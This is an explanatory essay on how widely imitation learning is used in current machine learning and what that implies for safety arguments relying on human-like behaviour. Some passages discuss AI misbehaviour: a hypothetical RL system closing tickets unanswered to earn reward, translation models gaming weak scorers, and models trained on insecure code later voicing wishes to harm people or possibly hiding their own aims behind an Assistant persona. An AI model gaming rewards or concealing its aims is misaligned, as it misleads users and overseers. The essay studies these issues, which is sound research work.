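# How common imitation learning is in current machine learning, and what that means for safety proposals built on it

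## What counts as imitation learning

Imitation learning means training a machine learning system to reproduce the behaviour of someone who already knows how to do a task. A person drives a car, translates a sentence or labels a photograph, and training adjusts the system until its output resembles a record of what the person did. The main alternative is to score the system's attempts by their results, whether or not the attempts resemble anything a person would do. The difference matters for AI safety because several proposals for keeping capable AI systems under control rely on the systems behaving roughly as people do.

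The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation is a dominant way of training systems, although the field doesn't normally think of it as imitation. He granted that only a small minority of researchers explicitly work on imitation learning, which makes imitation look like an unusual goal. In his examples, object recognition systems copy the people who label photographs, translation systems copy human translators, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers.

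Christiano also named exceptions. Imitation was rarer in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores, though he thought the difficulty of writing down good scores was already pushing researchers towards it. Game-playing programs mostly pursue an objective that the rules supply, such as winning, although he pointed to a then-recent result on playing Go by copying experts. He thought the difficulty with scaling up imitation was that it might stop working, rather than that it would become dangerous. If it did stop working, he expected something else to replace or augment it.

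The note is a few paragraphs long and contains no counts, so it is best read as a hypothesis with three examples. "Replaced or augmented" also covers two quite different possibilities. If developers augment imitation with another kind of training, the finished system is only partly a copy of people, and an argument that such a copy is safe may not apply to the whole system.

### Two training objectives

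Christiano's three examples are all cases of supervised learning. A developer collects pairs of inputs (such as a photograph) and targets (such as the word "dog"). The system, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, produces an output for each input. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the target, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. If training goes well, the network then gives sensible outputs for photographs it was not trained on.

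A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation to a probability for each possible action. Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that when there are only a few possible actions, a policy is a classifier. It sorts situations into "steer left" and "steer right" as an image classifier sorts photographs into dogs and cats.

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning of a policy. Its data are pairs (s, a), where s is a situation the demonstrator faced and a is the action the demonstrator took. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the loss from a simple question: how probable are the recorded actions if the policy π is doing the choosing? Treating the pairs as independent, the answer is the product of π(a|s) over all of them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which policy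 comes out best, and a minus sign makes lower values better:

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs

A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives it probability 0.9, about 0.7 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so the penalty is large when the policy gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did. The independence assumption is false for most demonstrations, since one action leads to the next, but Santana accepts it as a convenience. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, he uses the squared distance between the policy's angle and the driver's.

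This formula is still the standard one. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) defines cloning as maximising the log-probability of the actions in human-provided demonstrations, which is the same formula with the sign reversed. The formula applies to text as well as to robots and cars. If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the cloning loss becomes the loss for predicting text, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls the fundamental training objective of modern language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a paper on imitation learning theory, makes the same connection.

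Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a score instead of a record. The system acts, and something (the rules of a game, a test program, a human judge) gives the result a number, the reward. Training then makes the system's own attempts more or less likely according to that number. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected total reward:

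J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here r is the reward for taking an action in a situation, T is the last step, and the expectation E averages over the situations and actions that the policy itself brings about. The expression doesn't include a demonstrator, and the cloning loss doesn't include a reward. Foster and colleagues judge an imitator by how far its J falls short of the expert's, but the imitator never observes the rewards used to calculate J.

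Imitation learning and RL can change a network in similar ways. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives a common RL update that also works by changing log π(a|s). In this update, however, a is an action the system itself took, and the size and direction of the change depend on what followed.

### A case where the objectives disagree

Suppose a help desk can respond to a certain complaint in three ways, and a file of 100 past tickets shows which response an experienced clerk chose for each. The company scores a ticket 1 if the computer lists it as closed by evening and 0 otherwise.

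| Response | Clerk's choices in 100 tickets | Average score | Probability after ideal cloning | Probability after ideal RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the standard reply | 80 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Phone the customer | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Close the ticket without answering | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The cloning loss here is −80 log p − 20 log q, where p and q are the probabilities of the standard reply and the phone call. It is lowest, at about 50, when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. A policy that phones 98 times in 100 and splits the remainder evenly between the other responses has a loss of about 369, even though it raises the average score from 0.58 to about 0.90. Cloning doesn't reward this improvement because the loss doesn't include the score. In Murphy's formulation, cloning minimises the KL divergence between the expert's choices and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability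 distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical.

RL learns to use the third response, closing tickets unanswered, which the clerk never did and which helps nobody. The standard worry about training on scores is that a system can earn them in ways its designers did not intend. But if the company removes that option, RL learns to phone every customer, and the customers do better than they did under the clerk. Moving away from the human record can therefore be an improvement or a failure, depending on how well the score captures what people want.

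### The broad and the narrow sense

Each ticket in the example is independent of the others. Researchers who describe their own field as imitation learning usually mean tasks in which each action changes the next situation. IEEE's overview *Imitation learning* treats this as the difference between the field and ordinary supervised learning, even where the data look the same. Bagnell similarly says that classical supervised learning assumes predictions have no effect on the world. An image classifier that mistakes a dog for a wolf still gets the same next photograph, but a car that steers slightly wide gets a different view of the road, and such errors can build up over many steps.

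Imitation in the narrow sense is learning how to act, step by step, from demonstrations, which are records of someone performing a task. Imitation in the broad sense is any training whose target is a record of what people produced or did, including labels, transcripts and text. Christiano's claim concerns the broad sense. He conceded that "imitation" might not be a useful way to think about labelling photographs, but held that it amounts to the same thing for the purpose of controlling AI. He has a point, because in both senses training pulls the system towards what a person did and not towards any further result. But we can learn little from labelled photographs about how a system would act over a hundred consecutive decisions, so evidence about one sense doesn't automatically apply to the other.

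Specialists also no longer require the demonstrator to be human. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that the term first covered techniques for mimicking people and now covers learning from any proficient agent, which they call the expert. *LM-GRASP* (2026), for example, trains a policy to put jobs in order, one at a time, by using the ordinary cloning loss to copy a search algorithm. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, and that a network trained to copy one can run faster and handle much larger problems. *LM-GRASP* counts as imitation learning in the specialists' sense, but it doesn't learn from a record of human behavior, so it doesn't offer whatever reassurance comes from a system's resemblance to people.

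### Three questions for deciding cases

The label "imitation" is not very informative, so it is more useful to ask the same three questions about every system. Is the training target a record of human behaviour? Does training score the system on how well it matches that target, or on results? Does the system's output replace something a person would otherwise do? A translation system trained on human translations is a straightforward case of imitation because the target is what a translator wrote, the loss measures how closely the system matches it, and the output replaces a translator's work. A chess program trained only on wins and losses also produces moves that a person might have made, but its training uses no human record and scores only results.

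Weather forecasting shows that training a model to match data is not enough to make it imitation learning. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how AIFS, the machine-learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), first learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and is then trained to forecast up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version uses mean squared error, the same loss Santana gives for cloning a driver's steering. The two methods are mathematically similar, but AIFS is trained to match ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which comes from observations and a physics-based model and does not record anyone's behaviour.

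Predicting protein structure is similar, although people ran the laboratory measurements that supply the targets. A rough test of whether targets are a human record is whether they would change if different people did the work and everything else stayed the same. Another competent laboratory should find nearly the same arrangement of atoms, and where it doesn't, one of the laboratories has made an error. But another competent translator would write a different sentence without either translator necessarily being wrong. Labels for photographs fall somewhere in between, because the animal is a dog whoever labels it, but the labeller chooses "dog" over "spaniel" or "pet".

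Click prediction is harder to classify. Websites commonly train models to predict whether a visitor will click on an advertisement. The target is a record of what people did, and the loss rewards the model for matching it, so click prediction is imitation learning in the broad sense defined above. But the model outputs an estimate rather than acting in the visitor's place, and the website uses that estimate to choose which advertisement to show, often to increase revenue. The combined system therefore uses an accurate model of people to pursue an objective those people may not share. If a developer instead used the same network, with the same training data and loss, to simulate visitors browsing a test version of the site, its output would stand in for their behaviour, and there would be little reason not to call this imitation. A count of imitative systems should probably list click predictors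 separately, because they don't support arguments that rely on a system acting like a person.

### Imitation by way of a reward

Some methods use reinforcement learning to imitate demonstrations, so we can't tell whether a model was trained to match demonstrations or to achieve results just by checking whether its developers used reinforcement learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them, then trains a policy on that reward with ordinary RL. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that cloning learns how an expert solves a task, while inverse reinforcement learning learns why the expert acts that way. Murphy notes that infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so the method needs some further principle for choosing among them. One common choice is to assume that the expert follows a course of action with probability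 proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which makes high-reward courses likely without assuming that the expert is perfect. The method also takes a lot of computation, since many versions have to solve an RL problem each time they update the reward estimate.

Adversarial imitation removes the separate step of searching for an explanation of the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon's version trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the policy gets a higher reward the more strongly the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. The discriminator gives the expert 0.9 and the learner 0.3. The learner improves until it gets 0.7, and the discriminator then retrains on the new behaviour and lowers its score to 0.5. Ideally, this continues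 until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

Both methods aim to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon prove that if inverse RL may choose any reward function, without a penalty for complexity, then the policy that RL learns from the inferred reward visits the same situations and takes the same actions, in the same proportions, as the expert. With a finite set of demonstrations the match can only be approximate, and practical algorithms deliberately relax the requirement for an exact match.

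Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis allow that a policy trained on a recovered reward may outperform the expert. Christiano took a stricter view of a well-known method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he argued that it directly imitates the expert despite using RL, will never exceed the expert's performance, and will reproduce every quirk its linear measurements can pick up. His example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The inferred "reward" may then be "whoever collects a star is human", and a learner that tries to collect stars can finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. The disagreement seems to be about what the recovered reward represents. Optimising it harder can produce better play than the expert's if it captures the expert's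 actual goal, but if it captures only what distinguishes the expert from the learner, the learner can gain only a closer resemblance to the expert.

Knowing that a developer "used RL" is not enough to tell whether the system imitates anyone; one also needs to know where the reward came from.

### What "how common" could mean

Even with these definitions, the answer to Christiano's question depends on what one measures. One could count systems, so that a small model for sorting photographs and a large language model each count once. One could also measure the share of training data that consists of human records, or the share of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used for imitation. Or one could ask how much of the finished system's behaviour comes from imitation, regardless of its share of the data or compute.

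Measuring imitation by data, compute or behavior can give very different answers. Suppose the help desk trains a system to imitate its clerk on a million old tickets, then runs RL on a few thousand new ones, with hundreds of attempts at each. The training is almost entirely imitation when measured by data, but it may be mostly RL when measured by compute, because each attempt uses compute without adding a human record. If the system has learned that closing tickets unanswered earns full reward, the clerk's example has very little influence on how it chooses to respond, though the few emails it sends may still sound like hers. Conversely, a handful of demonstrations might teach a system which of several equally high-scoring approaches people prefer, and so determine most of what users see, despite being a tiny share of the data and compute.

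Counting the systems that use imitation learning is probably closest to what Christiano meant by a dominant paradigm, and his three examples support that reading. But safety arguments that rely on a system acting like a person depend on how much of its behaviour is imitative, which is also the hardest to measure.

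## Image recognition, speech transcription and translation

In 2016 the leading systems in all three fields Christiano named learned mainly by copying people. Developers in 2025 and 2026 still use human labels, transcripts and translations, but often for a smaller part of training, or indirectly through other models.

### Images: from labels to captions to neither

In 2016, the standard way to build an image recognition system began with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted by hand into categories. A network learned to output the category the labellers had chosen, and developers reused what it had learned for other tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Researchers moved up to a private collection of 300 million labelled images, but labelling by hand is slow, so others used the text that already accompanies pictures on the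 web. In the method that OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021, a network learns to match captions with pictures. People wrote those captions, though not to train a classifier. SigLIP 2, a recent model of this kind, learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, learns from photographs without labels or captions, using the network's own output as its target. Training uses two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph, and two versions of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student learns to give a small crop the same output as the teacher gives a large one, so that a dog's ear and the whole dog end up with related descriptions. It also learns to predict the teacher's output for hidden patches. When long training began to blur fine detail, Siméoni and colleagues restored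 it by training the network to match the similarities that an earlier version of itself had found between parts of each image.

People still influence the result through the choice of pictures. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and used a clustering program to cut these to 1.689 billion, so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. They added images resembling those in other researchers' datasets, and a tenth of the training used ImageNet photographs alone, without the labels. In a shorter trial, choosing images by their resemblance to existing datasets raised accuracy on a species-recognition test from 70.1% to 86.0%.

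Labels are also used at the end, because DINOv3 outputs lists of numbers. A developer who wants the word "dog" has to train a small additional component on labelled examples. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* says this takes only a small amount of annotated data. These labels determine which words the finished system uses and where it draws the line between them, though most of its ability to tell things apart comes from DINOv3's earlier training.

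Which training approach works best depends on the task. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) found that a DINOv3 network with 840 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 74.68% at dividing outdoor scenes into regions such as road and vegetation, while a label-trained network more than three times its size scored 66.05%. The two also differ in architecture, so training doesn't explain the whole gap. Training on captions works better when a system has to discuss what it sees. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image networks by how well they work inside a language model, and versions of SigLIP 2 take the top nine places. *RADIO1D* (2026) also notes that DINOv3 is weak at reading text in images. An assistant that answers questions about photographs has therefore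 probably learned to interpret images partly from human captions.

### Speech: machines as transcribers

Speech systems went through a similar change. They were still trained to produce transcripts, but the transcripts came from different people. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of labelled audio from the internet, according to *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023). OpenAI's paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), thanks "the millions of people" involved in creating the data, and these are roughly the people Whisper imitates.

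Other developers then used Whisper to transcribe speech. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech in the languages of the European Union, includes 441,000 hours that Whisper transcribed, nearly half of the total. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (January 2026) describes training the part of the system that processes sound on about 40 million hours of machine-transcribed speech, almost 60 times the amount used to train Whisper.

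Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a current system in more detail. Its sound-processing network first learns to predict masked stretches of speech, using tens of millions of hours of recordings without transcripts. Several existing speech recognisers then transcribe a large collection of web audio, and a voting procedure combines their versions. The system trains on the transcripts that remain after filters discard the unreliable ones. In the next stage, the best version so far writes transcripts for training its successor, and the developers repeat the cycle. The existing recognisers presumably learned at least partly from human transcripts, so the system still imitates people indirectly, through one or more other models.

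Both companies finish with reinforcement learning. Alibaba uses only about 50,000 utterances, which would be roughly 140 hours if each lasted ten seconds. Tencent trains three specialist models on rewards for accuracy, correct keywords and fluency, then trains a single model to match the specialists' word choices on its own draft transcripts. Rewards for accuracy keep the system close to imitation, because accuracy has to be measured against some transcript, but a reward for fluency could move it further away, since a hesitant speaker's exact words are not fluent.

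### Translation: people as judges

Translation has changed the most since 2016, when systems learned from parallel text (documents paired with their human translations). By 2025, most entrants in WMT, the field's main annual contest, were building on large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model. Large language models learn to predict human text of all kinds before they are trained on translation.

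Cohere's entry for 2026, described in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), shows what the specialised training now looks like. It has five stages, and only the first uses human parallel text. In the second, the model mostly copies translations that other models wrote and an automatic judge approved. The third stage is preference training. The model drafts a translation, a second model marks the errors, a third corrects them, and training makes the corrected version more likely than the draft. The fourth is reinforcement learning on a language model's quality scores, and the fifth is a short round of preference training to repair what the fourth damaged. The model's score on Cohere's automatic measure of quality rose from 71.3% after the first stage to 81.8% after the last.

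Some training data is still written by people. To teach levels of formality, Cohere's team collected text that people had written on social media in eight languages, such as Polish and Japanese, and had a model translate it into English. The translation model is then trained to produce the original text from the English. This technique, called back-translation, provides human-written targets without human translators. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping human translations for languages with little data. For the others, Gemini generates 128 translations of each passage, and the one with the highest automatic score is kept.

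The automatic scores depend on people. One of TranslateGemma's reward models learned from translation errors that human raters marked for WMT between 2020 and 2023. Such ratings are plentiful. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the 2026 evaluation. When a model is trained to raise a score built this way, the human data consists of opinions about translations, and the model can produce wording that no translator would have chosen as long as it scores well.

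Developers have a reason to want that freedom, since professional annotators in the 2025 contest placed the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Cohere's team discards a document as too easy if the model's translation already beats the human reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a related result from an automatic scorer. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while translations that people produced by editing an existing draft averaged 1.3. The scorer may simply favour polished text, so this is weaker evidence than the annotators' judgements.

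Translation systems can also earn high scores without translating well. One entrant in 2025 came first on automatic measures in all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it well below the best systems. *GRRM* (2026) reports severe failures when a translation model trains against a weak scorer, and attributes them to the scorer rather than the kind of model being trained. *Index-Translate* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit such failures by repeatedly retraining the scorer on the model's latest output. Even its final comparison depends on the judge. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general OpenAI model, gets the highest mark on the 2026 test when it judges the translations itself, but it falls behind several specialised translation systems on another test, where a different program compares each translation with a reference.

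### Copying a labeller's mistakes

Suppose labellers sort 1,000 photographs into dogs and wolves, and their only mistake is to label all 50 huskies as wolves. A model that imitates them perfectly makes the same 50 errors. It is right 95% of the time but scores 100% on a test that the same labellers marked, so the errors don't show up in its score. Hiring more labellers doesn't help if they also mistake huskies for wolves.

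Random mistakes are much less harmful. If three labellers each err on 5% of photographs independently, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same one:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If five labellers are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong about 0.1% of the time. A network can get a similar benefit from one label per photograph. If 95% of the labels on similar pictures are "dog", the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. A classifier that outputs the most probable label will then output "dog" every time. It can be more accurate than any of the people it learned from, provided it learns the general pattern and doesn't memorise individual mistakes.

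Tencent's voting procedure relies on this kind of averaging and has the same limit. It removes an error that only one recogniser makes, but if all of them learned from similar audio and mishear the same surname, the error survives the vote. Alibaba's team trained a model to mark when each word begins and ends. The training labels came from an older program and contained both random noise and systematic shifts. The trained model's timings were 67% to 77% closer to human ones than those of competing methods. Averaging can explain why the noise disappeared, but an identical shift in every label would have remained, so the shifts must have varied or something else in the training must have corrected them.

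Replacing many human labellers with one model avoids disagreement between labellers but makes consistent errors more likely, because the model's weaknesses affect every example. Cohere's team trained a model to detect translation errors, found that human annotations alone barely improved it, perhaps because the annotators were inconsistent, and switched to annotations from a strong model. The team's reinforcement learning stage made translation worse in several languages with little data, which the team traced to the judge model's weakness in those languages.

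Consistent errors also make progress harder to measure. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* says that on several public tests, speech models have reached the limit set by annotation errors. A system that transcribes a word correctly is marked wrong wherever the official transcript has an error.

### Judgements and outcomes

A label can record what someone thought or what turned out to be true. For example, one network might learn to predict a radiologist's reading of chest scans, while another learns to predict biopsy results from the same scans. If radiologists regularly overlook a faint kind of tumour, the first network learns to overlook it too, but the second can learn to spot it because biopsy results don't depend on what the radiologist noticed.

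In practice, biopsy labels also depend partly on human judgement. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when something already looks suspicious, so the tumours they overlook may be missing from the data unless someone adds later diagnoses. A pathologist also has to interpret the tissue, although it gives much more direct evidence of the disease. In speech transcription, a transcriber's text records what the transcriber heard, but the text of an audiobook existed before the recording, so a network that learns from it isn't limited by anybody's hearing. Translation has no equivalent of the biopsy, so people, or models trained on their opinions, have to decide which translations are good.

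### Is labelling behaviour?

One can object that labelling isn't behaviour in any useful sense. A labeller's click has no next step and belongs to no plan, and if copying it counts as imitation, then so does most supervised learning. Christiano's reply was that "from an AI control perspective, it's all the same". The three questions give different answers for different systems:

| System | Is the target a human record? | What does training score? | Does the output replace a person's work? |
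|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ImageNet | Yes, labels | Match | Yes, a labeller's |
| DINOv3 before any labels | No, its own outputs | Match | No |
| Whisper | Yes, transcripts | Match | Yes, a transcriber's |
| Hy ASR 3.0 | Mostly at one or more removes | Match, then rewards | Yes, a transcriber's |
| North Small Translate | Partly, mostly in early training | Match, then judged quality | Yes, a translator's |
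| Network trained on biopsies | No, outcomes | Match | Yes, a radiologist's |

The reply works for the ImageNet classifier and for Whisper, because training doesn't reward them for anything that happens after their output. The same is true of the network trained on biopsies, although it doesn't imitate anyone. It learns from a fixed set of past cases, so its outputs during training can't change the correct answers. This protection comes from the fixed target, whether or not the target records human behaviour. Acting as a person would is a separate property that only a record of human behaviour can supply. Christiano's "all the same" is right about the fixed target, but DINOv3 and the biopsy network don't support a safety argument that needs human-like conduct.

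North Small Translate is a harder case for Christiano's reply, because it does what translation systems did for users in 2016, which is to translate a document. Part of its training rewards any output that the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. As Christiano thought they might, translation developers have supplemented imitation with the kind of scored training he had listed as an exception.

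## Language models trained to predict human text

The translation systems that did best in 2025 began as general language models, which get most of their knowledge and fluency from pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes pretraining as predominantly imitation learning, though most developers call it prediction.

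### Next-token prediction as behavioural cloning

In behavioural cloning terms, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the document. Each action changes the situation only by adding that token to the end.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The ferry to Oban leaves at nine", with each word as one token. A partly trained model starts from "The ferry" and assigns the made-up probabilities below to the words that come next. The loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of each probability.

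| Text so far | Writer's next word | Model's probability | Loss, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry | to | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| The ferry to | Oban | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| The ferry to Oban | leaves | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| The ferry to Oban leaves | at | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The ferry to Oban leaves at | nine | 0.1 | 3.3 |

The total is 13.3 bits. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0001, and −log₂ 0.0001 is also 13.3, so this is the same sum over recorded actions as the cloning loss. With text, we don't need to assume that the actions are independent. Each probability is already conditional on all the earlier words, so their product is the model's probability for the whole continuation.

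If a page says "The ferry to Oban left at nine", training adjusts the network to make "Oban" a little more likely after "The ferry to" and other destinations less likely. The loss doesn't depend on whether the ferry left at nine or whether the page helped anyone catch it. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly published models, compares a document to a dataset in which each token is a label for the text before it. A document that contains "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many good ones.

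During training, a language model always predicts the next word from the human writer's text. In use, it also predicts from words it has written itself, so a badly chosen word can leave it continuing from text unlike anything in its training. Foster and colleagues expect that the errors seen in practice come from how well a model has learned the writers' distribution, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the more realistic case in which no setting of the network can match the writers exactly. In that case, better training methods can reduce the build-up of errors, but computationally efficient methods can only reduce it so far.

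### The text and its authors

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two DeepSeek-V4 models, on 33 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 25 trillion words, which would take roughly 190,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The text includes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and technical reports. According to DeepSeek's model card, some of it comes from the public internet and some from companies that license their data. DeepSeek also tries to filter out web pages that software has generated in bulk.

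The Institute of Foundation Models gives a fuller list of sources. It trained four of its six models on 22 trillion tokens and the largest on 15.1 trillion. The human writing includes Wikipedia, old books, court opinions, patents, proceedings of the European Parliament, medical papers, programmers' questions and answers, chat logs from a technical support channel, and billions of ordinary web pages. About 10 trillion tokens are machine-written, and for these the model is copying another model. By the end of pretraining, the largest model's average loss was about 1.4 bits per token, compared with 2.7 in the ferry example.

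### How predicting text differs from copying a person

The help-desk clerk in the earlier example was one person, but pretraining text has millions of authors. Suppose half of them are British and write "colour" 99% of the time, and half are American and write it 1% of the time. The best probability for the first "colour" in a document is 0.5. Once the word has appeared, the author is 99% likely to be British, and the best probability for the next one is

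0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.98

To get a low loss, a model has to infer from the text who is probably writing, including how skilled or careless they are, and continue accordingly. For example, if a prompt reads like the work of a careless programmer, the most accurate prediction is more careless code. So anyone who argues that the model will "act like a person" has to specify which person.

The record also leaves out much of what the writer did, such as the notes and abandoned drafts that shaped an essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that people write some text over hours or days, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. The Institute of Foundation Models found that web text rarely shows planning or weighing of alternatives, and used a model to write trillions of tokens of text that does.

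Writers also report facts they didn't have to work out. Whoever wrote the ferry sentence presumably looked at a timetable. If the model had learned that timetable from another page and gave "nine" a probability of 0.8, its loss on the word would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.3. Yudkowsky gives harder cases, such as news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, which describe events their authors may not have been able to predict.

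His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but the model gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. No model is likely to manage this for very large primes, but a model that got better at factorising would keep lowering its loss, even after it had overtaken the author. Someone could then give the model a new product and get back factors that the author might not have been able to find. Training on human text therefore doesn't limit a model to what the people who wrote the text could do.

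### Simulator, predictor or imitator

Yudkowsky concludes that these models are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they thought the way humans do. He compares a model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes. She can act them out correctly without being as error-prone as you are.

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what kind of system training produces. Others disputed his claim that the task is harder than being a human, since people can also do better or worse at human tasks. In the discussion, he endorsed a more modest reading, that the task, like chess, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. The factorising example supports that reading. His conclusion about how models think needs evidence from the models themselves, which the essay doesn't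 provide.

The word "simulator" comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus applies it to any model trained with a predictive loss on data such as text, code or game states (quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*). Such a model can generate a whole sequence by repeatedly predicting what comes next and sampling from the predicted probabilities. Scott Alexander's *Janus Simulators* contrasts this picture with earlier ideas about AI, such as an agent with a built-in goal.

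"Predictor" and "simulator" are easier to reconcile than Yudkowsky's title suggests. "Predictor" describes what training rewards, and "simulator" describes what happens when someone uses the trained model to generate text. On either account, the character in the text is human-like, but the system that produces it may be quite different. Calling the system an "imitator of people" blurs this distinction.

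In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the simulator account to finished assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, an idea they credit to janus and others. They also propose that later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it.

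Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from models that developers trained to write insecure code when a user asked for ordinary code. These models later said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. The researchers explain this as an inference about character, much as the spelling "colour" is evidence of a British author. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a program is more likely to be malicious, so training on such programs makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect if the user's request asks for insecure code. This is good evidence for their account, because the target output is essentially the same and only what it implies about its writer changes.

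Marks and colleagues also cite studies of the networks' internal activity. For example, when researchers artificially strengthen patterns that are active on pretraining text in which a human is sarcastic or secretive, the Assistant behaves the same way. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The underlying model might only simulate the Assistant, or it might have aims of its own and play the Assistant when that serves them. A safety argument based on human-like behaviour needs something close to the first possibility, since a decent character offers little protection if another process decides when the character appears.

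### Comparing models with people in experiments

Researchers can measure how closely a language model's behaviour resembles people's by giving both the same psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on data from 90% of the participants and named the result Centaur. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so the training was behavioural cloning of human choices.

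On the remaining participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, using natural logarithms. Llama without fine-tuning on these experiments scored 0.58, close to the 0.56 scored by models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

Each of those predictions started from the participant's real earlier choices, so a wrong prediction couldn't affect the next situation. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through whole sessions in which it continued from its own choices. In a game where players choose between two options with uncertain payouts, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another task, its simulated sessions reproduced the range of learning strategies that participants used, rather than a single average strategy.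 Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. When a gambling game had three options instead of two, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a model designed by psychologists.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments. For the four tasks on which it did best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and it did so on two of them when given only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, though its predictions were better with the original text in every comparison.

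The result with the false command can also be read as accurate prediction. The rest of the transcript showed a participant who pressed other keys too, so an accurate predictor of that participant should ignore the command, even though a person taking part in the experiment would have obeyed it. On this reading, Centaur behaved as Yudkowsky's account would suggest, by predicting a record of someone else's choices. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success on new tasks, and quotes an outside assessment that they had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research programme.

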